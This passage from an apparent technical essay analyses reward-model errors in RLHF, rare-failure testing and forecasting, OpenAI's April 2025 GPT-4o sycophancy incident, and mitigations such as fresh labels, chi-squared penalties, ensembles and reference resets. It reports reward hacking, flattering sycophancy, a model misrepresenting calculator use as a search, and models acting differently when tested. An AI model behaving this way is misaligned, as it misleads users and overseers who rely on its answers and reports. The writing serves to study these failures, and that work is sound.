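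The training data in this argument come from the decisions the system faces, so they change as the policy changes. A large pointwise error on a response that the policy never gives causes no loss. If the policy starts to give that response, each occurrence causes a loss of at most ρ until retraining corrects the error.

This requires that nothing irreversible happens before retraining. AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. The delay k is measured in decisions rather than days, so a service that answers a million requests an hour and takes three days to retrain has a k of 72 million. A flaw shared by all those decisions can add up to a large loss even if each instance is minor.

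The argument also assumes that developers can compute U_t exactly. Christiano grants that they cannot, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He would settle for matching an aligned system in expectation. The argument also assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so he compares the system with the best model that training can find and regards this step as heuristic.

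The definition of low stakes excludes many of the most feared failures, which are sudden and irreversible. Christiano acknowledges this and proposes the low-stakes case as a subproblem that separates finding a good training objective from making a system robust. He also thinks low-stakes systems could still do great damage if people do not understand what they are doing, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody recognises as mistakes. Retraining corrects only errors that the feedback reveals. If annotators reward convincing invented sources, more feedback will make the policy better at inventing them.

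### What a clean test establishes

In a high-stakes use, developers need evidence that serious failures are extremely rare. Suppose they run n independent tests and find no failure. With a failure rate of p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still fail 300 times per million responses. A model that fails 100 times per million would pass such a test 37% of the time.

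Lowering the limit to one failure per million takes 3 million tests without a failure. If a system will answer a billion requests and even one failure would be catastrophic, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires a failure rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per request. Establishing that rate by direct testing would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send, graders recognise every failure, and the model behaves the same way whether or not it can tell it is being tested. It also applies only to the policy developers tested, and further optimisation changes that policy.

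### Forecasting rare behaviour

Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by estimating how close it comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response to a prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses can still have a small positive elicitation probability. These small probabilities add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

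The method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −ln(−ln Q(n)) grows linearly with ln n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in a test set. If Q is 0.0001 for n = 100 and 0.001 for n = 1,000, then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.9. The forecast highest probability for 100,000 prompts is therefore about 2%, twenty times the value for 1,000 prompts.

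In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the values gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets and used prompts from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their prompts.

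Another approach makes failures more common, then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model through activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations. The method weights each harmful response from this version by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. It can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would include a failure only about 5% of the time. Because the weights are density ratios, coverage matters here too. If the original model produces a harmful response that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually miss it.

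*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for rare failures in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that led to the most severe behaviour, generates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and 20% of the final sample crosses the target threshold, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ · 0.2, or 0.0002. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long output in 12 models and to repetitive output in ten of them, with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that the results do not estimate how often failures happen in deployment, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's token embeddings.

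OpenAI addresses deployment more directly by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an older model, remove its last response and have the new model write another. Language-model graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. This method measures the responses of the policy that developers intend to release, which a test on old responses does not.

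OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The error was much larger for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

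OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing, which can find a failure but does not estimate how often users will encounter it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

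On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

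The tests averaged over many conversations and missed behaviour that mattered greatly in some of them, much as a reward model can have a small average error but large errors on particular responses. But sycophancy was common enough for tests of that size to catch. OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release, and a test for sycophancy could probably have found it beforehand.

The feedback signal seems to have been a larger part of the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

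Such a signal can cause harm without any fitting error. Suppose the main reward is 0.6 for an honest answer and 0.4 for a flattering one, while the ratings reward is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings receive more than a third of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall, even if the reward model predicts every user's rating perfectly. The A/B tests partly relied on the same kind of ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing the mistake.

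OpenAI has not published measurements of its reward models' errors on these responses, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from inaccurate scores. The case is better evidence that a test can miss the same problems as the training signal than that a small average error hid large pointwise errors.

The incident also shows both sides of the low-stakes argument. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day; the rollback took about 24 hours. A few days of flattery probably did little harm to most users. But OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and one bad conversation may not be low-stakes for a user in crisis.

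### New labels on the policy's own responses

When average accuracy is not enough, developers can try to reduce one of the terms in the earlier bound:

true regret ≤ √( C_c · ε_RM ) + regret in r̂ + √( C_π̂ · ε_RM ).

The first and third terms limit the effect of the reward model's errors on the comparison policy and on the policy obtained.

Collecting new human judgements of the current policy's responses reduces the coverage coefficient C_π̂. If these responses make up a fraction a of the labelled data, C_π̂ is at most 1/a. If a is 10% and the average error on the combined data is 0.001, the third term is at most 0.1, however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

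In the 0.1% example, the policy trained with β = 0.1 gives flawed responses 13% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs of its responses, about 225 contain exactly one flawed response, compared with two per 1,000 in the original data. On these pairs, the 24-point gap between annotators' choices and the reward model's predictions is more than seven standard errors, so the new comparisons clearly show an error that was previously hidden.

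The new responses that standard RLHF samples during training do not have this benefit, because a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them. Song and colleagues analyze only this setting and leave methods that collect new preference labels to future work.

New labels guarantee coverage only of the policy that produced the responses, so the next policy may exploit a different error after developers refit the reward model. The labels also do little to reduce the first term if the current policy never produces the good responses that a better policy would give. They help only if annotators can recognise the flaw.

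### Pessimism and the chi-squared penalty

Another option is to keep the same data and make the policy more cautious where the data are thin. Suppose r̂ is never off by more than a known margin u(x, y). A pessimistic method maximises r̂ − u, which never exceeds r*, so it cannot overvalue the resulting policy. Its regret against the comparison policy π_c is at most 2 · E_{π_c}[ u ], so only π_c needs good coverage. For linear rewards, the feature-coverage bound described earlier provides a valid u, but finding one for a neural network requires much stronger assumptions.

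A chi-squared penalty, introduced earlier, makes the policy cautious without computing u. Huang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound of ¼ · √(C* · ε) on regret discussed earlier, use it to improve on best-of-n sampling. They first show why best-of-n falls short. For rewards between 0 and 1, n large enough and a comparison policy with an average coverage coefficient C, the regret is at most of order

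C · ln(1/√ε) / n + √( n · ε ).

The first term falls as n grows, because the sample becomes more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that is selected only because the reward model overrates it.

With C = 10, ε = 0.001 and all constants set to 1, the bound is smallest at n = 168, where it is 0.62. If ε falls to 10⁻⁶, the best n is about 2,700 and the bound is 0.08. Reducing the average error a thousandfold therefore lowers the bound by a factor of only about eight, while √(C · ε) falls by a factor of 32. Better analysis cannot remove this gap, because for every n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good coverage in which best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Best-of-n achieves the faster rate with a well-chosen n if the *largest* density ratio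 between the comparison and reference policies is small, but that ratio can be exponentially larger than the average one.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the policy

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max( 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ(x)) / β ),

where λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximises the expected learned reward minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. The algorithm estimates λ from a first batch of n responses. It then draws a second batch and goes through it in order, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) and returning the first one it accepts.

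The following table uses the version of the 0.1% example in which 10% of responses are excellent and have a reward of 0.8. The KL and best-of-n settings in the first two rows are close to the best possible for those methods.

| Method | Excellent responses | Flawed responses | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.085 | 73% | 8% | 0.68 |
| Best of 35 | 94% | 3% | 0.77 |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.29 |
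| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.03 | 98% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.001 | 79% | 21% | 0.63 |

A well-chosen n does nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty here. The advantage of the penalty is that β controls caution separately from the amount of sampling. For a fixed β and enough samples, the regret is at most of order

√( C · ε ) + β · C + ε/β,

and this bound does not get worse as n increases. Choosing β = √(ε/C) reduces the whole expression to order √(C · ε), matching the lower bound. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method did not show this decline.

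The best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually do not know. If β is too small, the policy exploits errors again. In the example, it gives only flawed responses once β is at most 0.0002. If β is too large, the policy barely improves. The penalty limits the damage from the reward model's errors but does not correct them, and it discourages every rare response, including good ones.

### Ensembles and shared errors

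Averaging several reward models can reduce the error of r̂ itself, provided their errors differ. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them (a different quantity from Christiano's ρ). The variance of the average error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ).

With five independent models, the variance of the averaged error is 0.2σ². If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) starts from this variance formula to analyze what happens when a policy selects responses by the models' average score.

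In the 0.1% example, suppose each of five reward models gives flawed responses either the correct score of 0 or the wrong score of 1. If two models are wrong, the average score is 0.4, below the 0.5 for ordinary responses, so optimisation no longer favours the flaw. If three are wrong, the average is 0.6 and optimisation still favours it. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would require only one correct model, but it would also penalise any good response that a single model undervalues.

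Disagreement between the models is an unreliable warning, because they can share an error. If all five give flawed responses a score of 1, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

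That evidence can also mislead. If an imperfect judge is used to measure true quality, its noise looks like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors, because the judges' noise then cancels out of the estimated covariance. Two closely related language models would probably not meet this condition.

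For the best of n responses by average score, they bound the expected regret against the best response in the sample by

2 · √( 2 · v · ln n ).

Here v describes how quickly large errors become rare, and errors must be at least as well behaved as those of a normal distribution with variance v. With v = 0.006, the bound is 0.47 for n = 100 and 0.66 for n = 10,000. It grows much more slowly than √(n · ε), because the assumption rules out the rare, large errors that dominate that bound. In the 0.1% example, the error has a variance of only 0.001, but the smallest valid v is about 0.072. The bound for n = 100 is then 1.6, which is too large to be informative on a scale from 0 to 1.

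Afrin and Shihab review earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training, but failures common to every member remained exploitable. In another study they cite, using ensemble disagreement to choose which responses to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

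The middle term of the bound, regret measured by r̂, can also remain large, because a training algorithm may fail to find responses with high learned reward even when the starting policy produces them fairly often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO. Its measure of coverage differs from C. For one prompt, coverage is 1 divided by the probability that the policy gives an optimal response, so a value of 6 means that one sampled response in six is optimal.

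Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%. A slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and the remaining 33% is spread over a great many worthless responses. The average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE adjusts each response's score in the policy in proportion to

π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − average reward ).

The best response's score rises by 0.065 times the learning rate, and the second-best response's by 0.140 times the learning rate. Because probabilities must add up to one, a response gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which here is 0.081 times the learning rate. The best response therefore loses probability, even though expected reward increases.

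Huang and colleagues call a severe version of this effect coverage collapse. In a problem they construct, the starting policy has a coverage value of at most 6, but training to within s of the maximum reward first raises that value to e raised to a power of order 1/√s. For s = 0.01 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, that is about 22,000. The learning signal for the best response nearly vanishes and training stalls, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a policy that close to optimal pulls it back strongly only after coverage has collapsed.

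The remedy is to reset the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals. A strong penalty then keeps each round close to its reference, but the policy can still move as far as necessary over successive rounds. In a simulation on a similar problem with resets every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training avoided the long plateau seen with REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies with fixed features, the starting policy's coverage governs how many samples and gradient steps are needed by several algorithms with resets, including a version of REBEL.

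The theory takes the reward as given, so its guarantees do not cover errors in a learned reward. Resets can worsen the effect of those errors by optimising r̂ more effectively. In the original 0.1% example, each round of exact optimisation with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e. Each round moves the policy at most about 0.12 nats from its latest reference, but after ten rounds 96% of responses are flawed, the same share as after a single optimisation with β = 0.05.

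Combining resets with new labels would address this more directly. If annotators judge the latest policy's responses before every round, and learned rewards stay between 0 and 1, one round at β = 0.5 can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 7.4 relative to the policy they judged. With an average error of 0.001 on those responses, the third term is at most 0.086.

The labels would still reveal the flaw only gradually. After the first round, about five in 1,000 pairs contain exactly one flawed response, too few to correct the reward model reliably. If nothing corrects it sooner, flawed responses make up 13% of the output after the fifth round, and the error is then easy to detect. Developers who release the policy after every round would expose users to the flaw in the meantime. That may be acceptable if an invented source wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but not if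 a doctor relies on it to choose a dose.
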